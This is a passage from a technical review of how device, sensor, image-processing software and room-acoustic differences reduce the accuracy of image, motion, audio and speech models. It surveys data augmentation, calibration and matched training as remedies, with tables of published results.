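Real photographs from the second phone gave the best result when used with the hidden-layer loss, but with relative entropy they barely improved on plain fine-tuning. The best simulated version reached 4.52% without any iPhone photographs, so it is more useful to a developer who does not know which phones will run the app. Gaussian noise did almost as well, although it does not resemble the difference between two phones.

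These rankings are uncertain. All the percentages are close to multiples of 0.3, as they would be in a test of about 330 images. If the test was that size, only two images separate the best simulated version from the best result with real photographs, and 11 separate the best result from plain fine-tuning.

Cidon and colleagues report that their methods reduce instability by up to about 75%, but they don't name the baseline. The figure is consistent only with comparing their best result, 3.91%, to the original 14 to 17%. That range came from five phones and a network without fine-tuning, while the 3.91% came from two phones. Compared with plain fine-tuning under the same loss, using matching iPhone photographs reduces instability by 46%, and using simulated distortion with relative entropy reduces it by 32%.

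Low instability is useful only if the network is also accurate, since a network that labelled every picture "backpack" would have no instability. In this experiment, stability training also slightly improved accuracy. The tests covered only two phones, so they do not show how well either approach would work on a third.

Some apps can avoid part of the problem by showing several answers, though the user then has to choose one. Counting a prediction as right if the correct label was among the top three raised accuracy and reduced instability, each by about 30%.

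### Newer networks and other pairs of devices

MobileNetV2 is a small, old network, but newer ones are also sensitive to the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Starting with a photograph from one type of camera, they then used each encoder to search for the matching photograph from the other type.

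Every encoder was less accurate in the search when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. In some cases, the share of searches that ranked the right photograph first fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. The encoders had placed some photographs close together because of the camera rather than the subject.

Ramos and colleagues also covered the central 95% of each image in another collection, leaving little of the subject visible. A simple classifier could still identify the camera's maker from an encoder's output more often than by chance. For encoders trained to match images with text, the classifier's accuracy was always above 20% and sometimes above 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine makers.

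These image-and-text encoders were the most sensitive to the type of camera. Ramos and colleagues suspected this was because they were trained without strong augmentation. When the researchers trained such a model with and without augmentation, the version trained with it retained less information about how the images had been taken and processed. This supports the idea behind stability training, but it does not prove that augmentation explains the differences among all 47 encoders.

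Comparing devices is harder when each photographs different objects. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reports results for 13 classes of waste photographed with two phones. In 11 classes, the accuracy of three networks differed between phones by at most 3.6 percentage points. For mango and potato peel, the gap was 9.7 to 27.6 points, but one phone had taken all the photographs of the hardest objects, so the gap reflects the objects rather than the phone. Even in the classes with small gaps, a network might still classify the same object differently depending on the phone.

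Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, avoided this problem by photographing the same 103 water samples with two phones. Their network estimates how cloudy water is, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), from a photograph taken inside a 3D-printed box with fixed lighting. They trained it only on photographs from a Samsung Galaxy A52. The table gives the network's average error in NTU on samples left out of training.

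| True cloudiness (NTU) | Samsung | Huawei P60 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.13 | 4.74 |
| 20 to 50 | 2.61 | 19.10 |

The network worked almost equally well on both phones in fairly clear water but failed on the Huawei in cloudy water. Above 10 NTU, its average absolute error on the Huawei equaled its average underestimate, so it must have underestimated every sample. Random noise would have caused errors in both directions. The Samsung used manual exposure and the Huawei automatic exposure, so the settings may have contributed as much as the hardware.

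A systematic error like this calls for calibration, but a single formula was not enough. Olivares and colleagues fitted a correction for scale and offset, always using samples other than the one they were correcting. It reduced the Huawei's overall error from 6.9 to 3.3 NTU, but raised its error between 5 and 10 NTU from 0.70 to 2.56 NTU. Because the study's threshold for flagging a sample is 5 NTU, larger errors just above that value could make the phone worse at flagging samples even though its overall error fell.

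### Motion sensors and microphones

Phones and watches also use motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking and cycling. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015) examined 36 phones and watches of 13 models and traced lower accuracy in large deployments partly to differences in hardware and operating systems.

The software matters because it controls when the sensor takes a reading. According to Yao (2018), heavy multitasking can make the sampling rate unstable, because the operating system often fails to timestamp readings accurately. If a network expects 100 readings a second but a busy phone delivers only 80, a batch of 100 readings covers 1.25 seconds instead of one, and someone walking at two steps a second appears to be walking at two and a half.

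In *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2018) at Bell Labs addressed both hardware and software differences between devices. They argued against fixing each cause separately, for example with better components or a steadier operating system, and instead used data augmentation to train deep networks that tolerate the variation. This reduced errors by 9% for motion sensors and 17% for audio, in aggregate over a range of classifiers. These reductions are relative, so a classifier that was wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong 18.2% of the time after a 9% reduction.

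For microphones, later studies give a precise recipe for simulating another device. A microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, a pattern called its frequency response. *PhyAug*, a method for adapting networks to a particular microphone, measures this response and applies it to existing training data:

1. Play five seconds of white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, to the new microphone.
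2. Estimate the microphone's frequency response F from the recording.
3. Convert each training recording into its spectrum x, which gives the strength of each frequency over time.
4. Multiply the two, frequency by frequency, to obtain F ⊗ x.
5. Train on the result with the original label.

If the new microphone records a frequency at half strength, F is 0.5 at that frequency, and the method halves the strength of the training recordings there. This imitates a systematic error rather than random noise. In tests of speech and single-word recognition, changing the microphone lowered accuracy by 15 to 35 percentage points. *Physics-Directed Data Augmentation for Deep Model* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method recovered 37% to 72% of the lost accuracy.

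The measured curve may be slightly wrong, and it does not capture every difference between microphones. Nguyen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness against Sensor Heterogeneity in Acoustic Sensing*, therefore also vary the curve during training. They replace F with e^α ⊗ F, where α contains one adjustable number for each frequency. They search for values of α that increase the network's errors, then train the network on the altered recordings.

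The table gives accuracy in per cent for recognising spoken keywords. The middle column is the average over five other microphones.

| Training method | Original recordings | Other microphones | Data needed from each new microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 75.4 | None |
| Measured response (*PhyAug*) | 90.2 | 84.0 | White noise |
| Measured and varied response | 94.5 | 89.0 | White noise |
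| Adaptation with real recordings (DSAN) | 92.6 | 87.9 | Half as much as the original training data |

Varying the response recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy, compared with 52% for the measured response alone, and did not reduce accuracy on the original recordings. Most of the improvement did not require the search for difficult cases, since randomly chosen variations still gave 87.8% accuracy on the other microphones. The full method took about an hour to train, three times as long as *PhyAug*.

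This method is close to matched training, because the developer measures the response of each microphone that the network will use. It does not account for changes to the sound before it reaches the microphone. When Nguyen and colleagues put some microphones in a box, covered others with cloth and left the rest on the floor, accuracy was only about 60 to 70%, though still higher than with the two other methods they tested under those conditions.

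The method also gives a mathematical lower limit on accuracy for microphones whose recordings differ from the training data by no more than a given amount. For differences as large as those among the test microphones, this limit was 40 to 60%, far below the measured accuracy. *Mic2Mic* (Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues, 2020) instead handles microphone differences with a separate learned component while the system is in use.

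With wearables, a whole sensor can be missing because its battery is flat or the user left it at home. *HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) simulates missing sensors in training. For each example, it removes each type of sensor with a probability of 25%, each body location with 25% and each remaining channel with 20%. The network learns to produce similar outputs for different subsets of the same readings, much as in stability training.

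Their program also rescales each sensor's readings to mean 0 and variance 1. This removes any constant offset or gain error but also discards information about how vigorous a movement was.

Mohammadpour and Shaeri pretrained the network on recordings from 173 people in eight collections, each time leaving out the collection used for testing. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every activity equal weight and penalises missed activities and false detections. On devices absent from training, the pretrained network scored on average 0.066 higher than the same network without pretraining.

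When half of the sensor channels were removed during testing, the pretrained network kept 73.8% of its original score. The same network without pretraining or simulated sensor loss kept 64.1%. Tests that left out parts of the method suggest that the simulated sensor loss was the main reason for the difference.

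## A change of image-processing software between training and use

A network's input can change even with the same camera if developers train the network with one image-processing program and run it with another. Two programs can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. Each program gives the same result every time, so the difference is a systematic error rather than random noise.

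Speed is one reason to switch programs. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, timed 12 decoders, which turn image files into pixels. On a mix of camera originals and social-media copies, the fastest ran at 1.4 times the speed of Pillow, a popular Python library. On large camera originals, the best average gain was only 9%.

### How decoders differ

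A JPEG file does not store pixels directly. It divides the picture into blocks, usually of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It stores brightness separately from colour, which usually has half the resolution in each direction. A decoder rebuilds the picture in four steps:

1. Multiply the stored numbers by scaling factors to recover the approximate strength of each pattern.
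2. Add up the patterns to obtain pixel values. This is the inverse cosine transform.
3. Enlarge the colour information to full size.
4. Convert brightness and colour into red, green and blue.

The second step calculates the pixel in row m and column n of a block as

f(m, n) = Σ α(k)·α(l)·F(k, l)·cos[(2m + 1)πk/16]·cos[(2n + 1)πl/16]

The sum runs over k and l from 0 to 7, F(k, l) is the strength of a pattern, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Some decoders use faster, less precise arithmetic here. According to *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019), even TensorFlow's default choice between a fast and an accurate method varies between systems. In the third step, some decoders repeat each colour value, while others blend it with its neighbours.

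*Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022) compared 14 versions of libjpeg, the software that many image programs use to read JPEG files. With default settings, the versions fell into three groups that produced different pixels from the same colour files. The oldest version and versions 7 to 9 gave different results for 990 of 1,000 pictures. In the median picture, the typical difference was only about 0.9 on the 0–255 scale. Greyscale pictures came out identical, so the differences arose in the handling of colour.

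Colour conversion can change pixels even without compression. Many hardware decoders output YUV, a format with one brightness value and two colour values, while most networks expect red, green and blue (RGB). Under a common television standard, an RGB pixel of (100, 150, 200) becomes (137, 157, 102) in YUV after rounding, and converting it back gives (99, 151, 199).

### A resizing example

Resizing can cause larger differences. Suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels, with values 0, 0, 100 and 200, to a single pixel. The new pixel's centre lies halfway between the second and third original pixels.

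| Rule | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (taking the right-hand pixel in a tie) | Copy the third pixel | 100 |
| Bilinear | (0 + 100)/2 | 50 |
| Area averaging | (0 + 0 + 100 + 200)/4 | 75 |

The differences depend on the scale. If the program shrinks the row to two pixels instead, bilinear interpolation and area averaging both give 0 and 150, because each new pixel covers only the two original pixels nearest to it. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026) confirmed that the two rules gave identical pixels at exactly half size on 145 electron-diffraction images. A developer who compares two resizers only at half size could therefore miss a difference that appears at other sizes.

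Two programs can produce different results with resizing rules of the same name. The bilinear rule in the table ignores the outer two pixels, so fine detail can vanish or turn into jagged patterns, an effect called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that Pillow prevents this by averaging over a wider area when it shrinks a picture more. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch used the same names for their rules but did not do this by default.

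Differences in how images are resized can change a network's predictions. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels across, either in one step or in five. Depending on the library and resizing rule, this choice changed 2% to 34% of the labels predicted by ResNet-18, a small classifier. Random noise of the same overall size often changed as many labels or more, so resizing errors do not seem unusually harmful for their size. The test did not measure whether the labels were correct.

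### The *SysNoise* benchmark

In *SysNoise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained each of more than 20 image models with one fixed set-up, then changed parts of the set-up during testing to measure the effect on accuracy. They compared four decoders and 11 resizing methods for the input images, and converted the images to YUV and back. They also changed details of the calculations inside and after the network.

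The table gives the loss of accuracy on ImageNet in percentage points. The decoder and resizing columns are averages over the alternatives. The models range from MCUNet, designed for a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory, to Swin-Base, a large vision transformer.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Decoder | Resizing | Colour conversion | Pooling rule | 8-bit numbers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
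| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 0.20 | – | 0.04 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.24 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.17 | – | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.97 | – | 0.55 | 3.59 |

Most single changes lowered accuracy by less than a point, but all the changes together made ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 was without them. Larger models within a family usually lost less accuracy. MCUNet's large combined loss came mainly from resizing; the worst resizing method alone lowered its accuracy by 9.31 points.

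#### Changes inside the network

The last two single changes in the table alter the network's calculations rather than its input, so they are not measurement errors. A pooling layer slides a small window over a grid of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position. If the last window extends past the edge, some systems drop it and others keep it. In ResNet-50, the layer produces a 56 by 56 grid without that window and a 57 by 57 grid with it. The other change, storing numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, saves memory and time but rounds the numbers more coarsely.

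These internal changes matter most for networks that locate objects. Wang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a detector built on ResNet-50, and scored it by mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. Combining all the changes lowered the score by 10.67 points from 37.36. When they tested the changes one at a time, the drops from the worst input changes added up to about 3.3 points, nearly all from resizing. The drops from changes inside or after the network added up to about 7.3 points, including 3.14 from the pooling rule and 2.39 from a different formula for the corners of the box around each object.

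Changing the pooling rule lowered the score of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene by 4.02 points, while no change to the input lowered it by more than 0.04. Training on altered images is unlikely to help much in such a case. The developer needs to make the training and deployment systems use the same pooling rule.

Changes can also interact. On its own, 8-bit storage lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points, but it lowered the score by 1.09 points when Wang and colleagues added it to other changes. They warn in *SysNoise* that a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. This happened with EfficientNet-B4, but the street-scene network lost less than the sum. A developer therefore has to test the complete system.

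### Remedies that did not carry over

Wang and colleagues then tested whether general methods for making networks robust would help. Augmentation methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's losses from changes of decoder and pooling rule, but increased its losses from changes of resizing method and number precision. No method helped with all five kinds of change tested, and adversarial training increased the losses from most of them.

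Adapting the model during use mostly made it perform worse. The researchers used TENT, which adjusts some of a network's weights on unlabelled test images to make its predictions more confident. The table gives the average loss in points.

| Model and change | Without TENT | With TENT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, decoder | 0.98 | 4.81 |
| ResNet-50, resizing | 0.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-50, colour conversion | 0.09 | 3.78 |
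| MCUNet, resizing | 4.02 | 4.76 |
| ViT-Tiny, colour conversion | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the input changes were too small for this kind of adaptation. The colour-conversion result for ResNet-50 supports this explanation, because the change itself was almost harmless and most of the 3.78-point loss probably came from TENT. In the worst case for MCUNet, where there was more to correct, TENT reduced the resizing loss from 9.31 to 6.22 points.

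### Mixed training

A more direct remedy is to include the software differences in training. In mixed training, the program picks a decoder or resizing method at random each time it loads training images. This is a form of noise training in which the errors come from real software.

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy (in per cent) for different resizing methods in training and testing. The average also includes two bicubic methods, which use a larger neighbourhood of pixels.

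| Resizing in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV nearest | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Mixed | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method lost 4.4 points under nearest-neighbour resizing. Mixed training removed most of this loss and lowered the result under Pillow's bilinear method by only 0.4 points. But a network trained with OpenCV's bilinear method alone had nearly the same average as the mixed one, so one well-chosen method provided most of the benefit of mixing.

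Cleaner images did not always improve accuracy either. The network trained on images resized with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method was less accurate on Pillow's bilinear images than on nearest-neighbour ones, although the bilinear images are less jagged and contain less aliasing.

Mixing decoders during training worked similarly. A network trained with Pillow's decoder fell from 76.4% to 75.3% when FFmpeg, a video program, decoded the test images. The mixed network scored 76.5% with Pillow and 76.4% with FFmpeg. In both experiments, the mixed network was tested only with methods used in its training, so the results do not measure how well it would handle an unfamiliar decoder or resizer.

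### Objects that look larger in training

Images can also differ between training and use when the software is the same. During training, developers often cut out a random part of each photograph and scale it to a fixed size. This adds variety, but Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that it also makes objects look larger in training than in testing.

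Suppose a bird is 250 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A square training crop that covers a quarter of the photograph's area is 500 pixels wide. Shrinking the crop to 224 pixels makes the bird 112 pixels wide. In testing, the standard procedure shrinks the whole photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, so the bird is 64 pixels wide.

For square photographs and crops, the ratio of the two sizes is

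size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

Here σ is the width of the training crop divided by the width of the photograph. The crop's share of the area, σ², varies uniformly from about 8% to 100%, so σ runs from 0.28 to 1. Its average is

⅔ × (1 − 0.28³)/(1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by 256/224 gives about 0.8, so on average an object in testing has about four fifths of its size in training.

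Using larger test images corrects this. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that size and 78.4% at 288 pixels, where objects look about 29% larger. At 448 pixels, accuracy fell to 76.6%. Larger images also change the inputs to the network's last layers, because ResNet-50 first averages each feature over a grid that grows from 7 by 7 positions at 224 pixels to 14 by 14 at 448. Averages over more positions are less often zero and vary less than those in training.

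Touvron and colleagues therefore fine-tuned only the final classifier and the last normalisation layer, using images prepared as in testing. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0%, at 384 pixels. Training at 224 pixels and then fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than training at 384 pixels from the start, and took 151.5 hours instead of 348.5. But using the network at 384 pixels takes more computation than at 224, because each image has nearly three times as many pixels.

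The method saves a little training time even if the test images stay at 224 pixels. Training at only 128 pixels and then fine-tuning for 224 took 124.1 hours, compared with 133.9 hours for ordinary training at 224, and the network reached about the same accuracy, 77.1%. A follow-up by Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet*, applied the correction to newer networks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 79.3%, half a point more than a version trained with 300 million extra unlabelled images.

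Fine-tuning for the test resolution may not suit every network. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) found opposite effects for convolutional networks and for large transformers pretrained without labels. But the two procedures it compared differed in more than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

### Fixing the pipeline or training for variation

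Developers who control the product's software should first make it prepare images the same way as in training. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy several image classifiers on phones lost because of common mistakes in preparing images.

| Mistake in the app | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19 |
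| Pixel values on the wrong scale | Up to 20 |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21–39 |

None of these mistakes makes the app crash. If a network was trained on values from −1 to 1 and receives values from 0 to 1, for example, the picture just looks washed out. *ML-EXray* finds such mistakes by comparing the output of each step in the app with that of a correct reference version run on the same images. The first step where the outputs differ is the likely source of the problem. Correcting that step restores the lost accuracy without retraining the network.

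Developers can also prevent these mistakes by storing the preparation steps with the network. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes a font classifier that uses one shared program to pad, resize and rescale images wherever the network runs.

Sometimes the images a network receives in use have already lost detail, and the developer has to change the training images instead. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) describes a network trained on medical images of 64 by 64 pixels. The test images were 28 by 28 pixels and were then enlarged to 64 by 64. Across 11 tasks, the network scored 0.568 on a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases and false alarms. Shrinking the training images to 28 by 28 pixels and enlarging them in the same way raised the score to 0.733. This is matched training with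 a systematic error, and it helped on all 11 tasks.

Preparing images correctly may remove only part of a mismatch. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) took a network trained on hospital ultrasound images and tested it on images from a cheap handheld probe. Stretching the probe's images to the required shape distorted the heads and gave an average error of 49.45 mm. Adding borders to keep the proportions reduced the error to 16.59 mm, and a two-stage method reduced it to 16.12 mm. That was still 6.9 times the error on hospital images, so the device or the way people used it probably mattered too.

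Training on varied processing is more useful when other people's software processes the images first. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tested programs that detect AI-generated pictures. On one collection, a single extra resize and JPEG save caused most of the drop in every detector's performance. Websites and messaging services often resize and recompress pictures, and a detector's developer cannot control how. Training on a mix of many resizers and compression settings is then reasonable, provided that the developer holds some out for the final test.

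## Speech recognition in noisy and echoing rooms

Developers cannot choose the rooms in which people will use a speech recogniser. Many standard speech datasets were recorded with microphones close to the person's mouth, but a smart speaker may be several metres away and pick up the voice mixed with its echoes and other sounds.

### How a room alters speech

A room's impulse response is what a microphone would record if someone made a single, very short click at the speaker's position. It starts with the direct sound, followed by echoes from the walls and furniture. Speech acts like a long series of clicks of different strengths, and the recording is the sum of the room's responses to all of them. This operation is called convolution, written ∗.

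Suppose the only echo arrives two samples after the direct sound, at half its strength. The impulse response is then 1, 0, 0.5, and the clean samples 4, 2, 0, 0 become 4, 2, 2, 1. Echoes of earlier speech fill the silence at the end. Real echoes last much longer. The reverberation time is how long they take to fall to a millionth of their original power. With a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds and the usual 16,000 samples per second, the echoes of each sample spread over the next 9,600 samples.

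The full measurement model is

y = (x ∗ h + Σ nᵢ ∗ hᵢ + d) ∗ m

Here x is the clean speech and h is the impulse response from the speaker to the microphone. Each nᵢ is a noise from one place, such as a television, with its own impulse response hᵢ. The term d is noise from all directions, and m is the microphone's response. The part in brackets comes from *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues). *Noise, Device and Room Robustness Methods for Pronunciation Error Detection* (Eklund, Diment and Virtanen) adds the microphone response.

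The echoes are a systematic error because they stay the same as long as nothing in the room moves. But a single calibration cannot remove them everywhere, because they depend on the room and on where the speaker and microphone are.

### Making a training example

To turn a clean recording into a noisy one, Ko and colleagues' program works as follows:

1. Choose a room and one of its impulse responses at random, and convolve the speech with it.
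2. Choose a noise and convolve it with another response from the same room.
3. Draw a signal-to-noise ratio from 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 decibels.
4. Multiply the noise by a factor α that produces this ratio, and add it to the speech at a random moment.
5. Train on the result with the original transcript.

If P_speech and P_noise are the average squared sample values, the factor is

α = √[P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10))]

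For a speech power of 0.04, a noise power of 0.01 and a target signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the noise's scaling factor α is √(0.04/0.1), or about 0.63. The scaled noise then has a power of 0.004, one tenth of the speech power.

Averaging power over a whole recording, including pauses, understates the signal-to-noise ratio during speech. If the person is silent for half of the recording, the average speech power is halved and the ratio comes out 3 decibels too low. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) therefore measure speech and noise power only while the person is talking, after adding the room's effects.

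### From several recording conditions to web audio

Speech researchers used this kind of training long before today's large models. Ko and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Lippmann, Martin and Paul on "multi-style training" for recognising single words. Karafiát, Veselý and colleagues (2017) note that recognisers trained only on noisy speech do poorly on clean recordings, just as those trained on clean speech do poorly in noise.

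Simulation later let researchers train on far more rooms than they could record in. *Generation of Large-Scale Simulated Utterances in Virtual Rooms to Train Deep-Neural Networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator, for the Google Home smart speaker, that covers millions of room sizes.

More recent recognisers learn much of this variety from real recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, some of it noisy. NVIDIA trained Canary on about 1.7 million hours, including YouTube recordings and speeches with live interpreters in the background.

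### How realistic must the simulated room be?

Engineers measure an impulse response by playing a rising tone through a loudspeaker and recovering the response from the recording. This is slow, so many developers simulate responses instead. The image method, a common choice, treats the walls of an empty, box-shaped room as mirrors for sound.

Ko and colleagues compared 325 recorded responses with simulated ones. They trained recognisers on 300 hours of telephone conversations and tested them on telephone calls and on five hours of speech from distant microphones. The table gives the word error rate in per cent, the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. The simulated responses in the table come from medium-sized rooms.

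| Training data | Distant microphones | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated echoes only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean and simulated echoes | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean and recorded echoes | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean and simulated echoes, with noises from single places | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Clean and recorded echoes, with noises from single places | 34.7 | 15.1 |

Recorded responses were better than simulated ones by 1.8 points without added noise, but by only 0.2 points with it. Keeping clean speech in the training data also helped, as it did for images. Training only on speech with simulated echoes made the recogniser worse on telephone calls, while training on both clean and echoing speech made it slightly better.

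Realism may still matter despite these results. The medium-sized rooms alone provided 20,000 simulated responses, and their greater variety may have made up for their lower quality.

In *Low-frequency Compensated Synthetic Impulse Responses for Improved Far-field Speech Recognition*, Tang, Meng and Manocha (2019) removed this difference by using 773 responses of each kind. They tested on other recorded responses, with recorded noise. A recogniser trained on clean speech had an error rate of 74.0%. Training with simulated responses lowered it to 15.6% and training with recorded ones to 11.8%, so simulation gave 94% of the improvement that recordings did. The comparison still favours the recorded responses because Tang and colleagues split them at random, which allowed the same rooms to occur in both training and testing.

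Tang and colleagues' simulator treated sound as rays, which leaves out how rooms strengthen some low frequencies and weaken others. They filtered the simulated responses to match the range of frequency patterns in recorded ones. This fairly simple correction lowered the error rate to 14.2%, closing over a third of the remaining gap.

A developer who knows where a product will be used may need only a few recorded room impulse responses. Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2018), in *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, found that a limited number of recorded responses, chosen to match the target environment, worked about as well as a large number of simulated ones, and that combining the two worked best.

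Choosing plausible rooms can also matter as much as simulating the sound accurately. Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, trained networks to clean up speech from six microphones before a recogniser transcribed it. Training on detailed simulations of furnished rooms gave a median error rate 4.3 points lower than training on simple simulations with randomly chosen room sizes and reverberation times. The difference shrank to 1.9 points when the simple simulations used the same sizes and reverberation times as the detailed ones. The researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the detailed simulator, but they tested all the networks on measured room responses.

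### Rooms and phones left out of training

The Finnish study by Eklund and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to new rooms and devices. Their network detects whether a Finnish speaker has made a particular pronunciation error when saying an English word such as "job" or "pull".

The researchers measured 78 room responses in five places, from a small office to a bomb shelter, and 148 device responses from phones, headsets and a tablet. They also collected 715 clips of background noise from 80 people. During training, the program applied a room or device response to each example with a probability of 30%. For each room test, they left out all the responses from one room and trained with the rest, and they did the same with device models.

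The table gives accuracy in per cent. The network trained and tested on clean recordings scored 88.6%, and always choosing the more common answer would score 73.7%.

| Distortion | Clean training, distorted test | Distorted training, distorted test | Distorted training, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 76.2 | 84.5–85.7 | 89.0 |
| Devices | 74.5 | 84.1–85.9 | 89.7 |
| Background noise | 75.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

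Training on distorted speech recovered most of the lost accuracy in every room and on every device left out of training. It did not reduce accuracy on clean recordings, perhaps because there were few of them and the network benefited from the extra variety.

Eklund and colleagues' largest reported gain, 12.9 points, comes from a different experiment that combined all three distortions. Accuracy was 75.9% with one distorted copy of the training data, 87.8% with 30 copies and 88.8% with 100. The gain therefore reflects the benefit of adding more distorted copies, not of training on distorted instead of clean data. The test used device makers and noise recordings that were absent from training, but the rooms were the same and only the microphone positions were new.

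Software generated all the distorted test recordings, although it used real room responses. This is probably a minor weakness, because Szöke and colleagues also played speech through loudspeakers in real rooms and concluded that software could imitate such recordings from measured responses and noise.

### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Good speech recognisers now lose little accuracy to added noise until it is almost as strong as the speech. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests of two NVIDIA models on audiobook recordings with added music and noise. Parakeet's word error rate was 1.9% with almost no noise, 2.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, and 4.8% at 0 decibels, where speech and noise are equally strong. It rose to 12.2% at −5 decibels. Canary was slightly more accurate at 25 decibels than with almost no noise, perhaps because its training data contained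 some background noise.

Accuracy depends on the kind of noise as well as its strength. *Oído* (2026) describes small recognisers that run on a five-dollar chip. The one that did best on clean speech had an error rate of 2.5%. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, its error rate rose to 2.7% with car noise, 7.2% with cafeteria noise and 25.9% with four other people talking.

Echoes remain difficult even without much noise. In *REMORA* (2026), a test of a voice-operated memory aid, mild echoes with a reverberation time of 0.35 seconds gave an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.3% for noise at 10 decibels.

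Saini and colleagues combined echoes and noise in *FFASR*. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in a room without echoes, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The test recordings are private, so developers cannot have trained on them. The table gives the word error rates, in per cent, of 15 leading publicly released recognisers.

| Condition | Average | Best | Worst |
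|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Distant, at least 14 decibels | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Distant, 8 to 12 decibels | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Distant, −2 to 6 decibels | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

These error rates are far higher than Parakeet's on audiobooks at similar noise levels. The echoes probably explain much of the difference, but the noises and speakers also differed. Thirteen of the 15 speakers were not native speakers of English.

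The test on close speech would have been a poor guide to choosing a recogniser, because the 15 systems were within two points of one another on that test but almost 30 points apart in the noisiest rooms. Compressed versions of larger models lost the most accuracy. The smallest Whisper model, which was not among the 15, had an error rate of 137% in the noisiest rooms because it repeated phrases and invented sentences.

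Most of the researchers work for the simulator's maker, so their check against a real office matters. Using measured instead of simulated responses changed error rates by 1.7 points on average for the leading systems, but by up to 12.7 points for less robust ones. The check covered only one office, so it doesn't show how accurate the simulator is elsewhere.

### Does extra noise training still help?

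If a recogniser has already been trained on a lot of noisy speech, adding more noise may help little. The clearest gains are in languages that the original training covered poorly. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, fine-tuned Whisper models on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese. Before fine-tuning, even the large model had an error rate of over 70% on clean speech in both languages.

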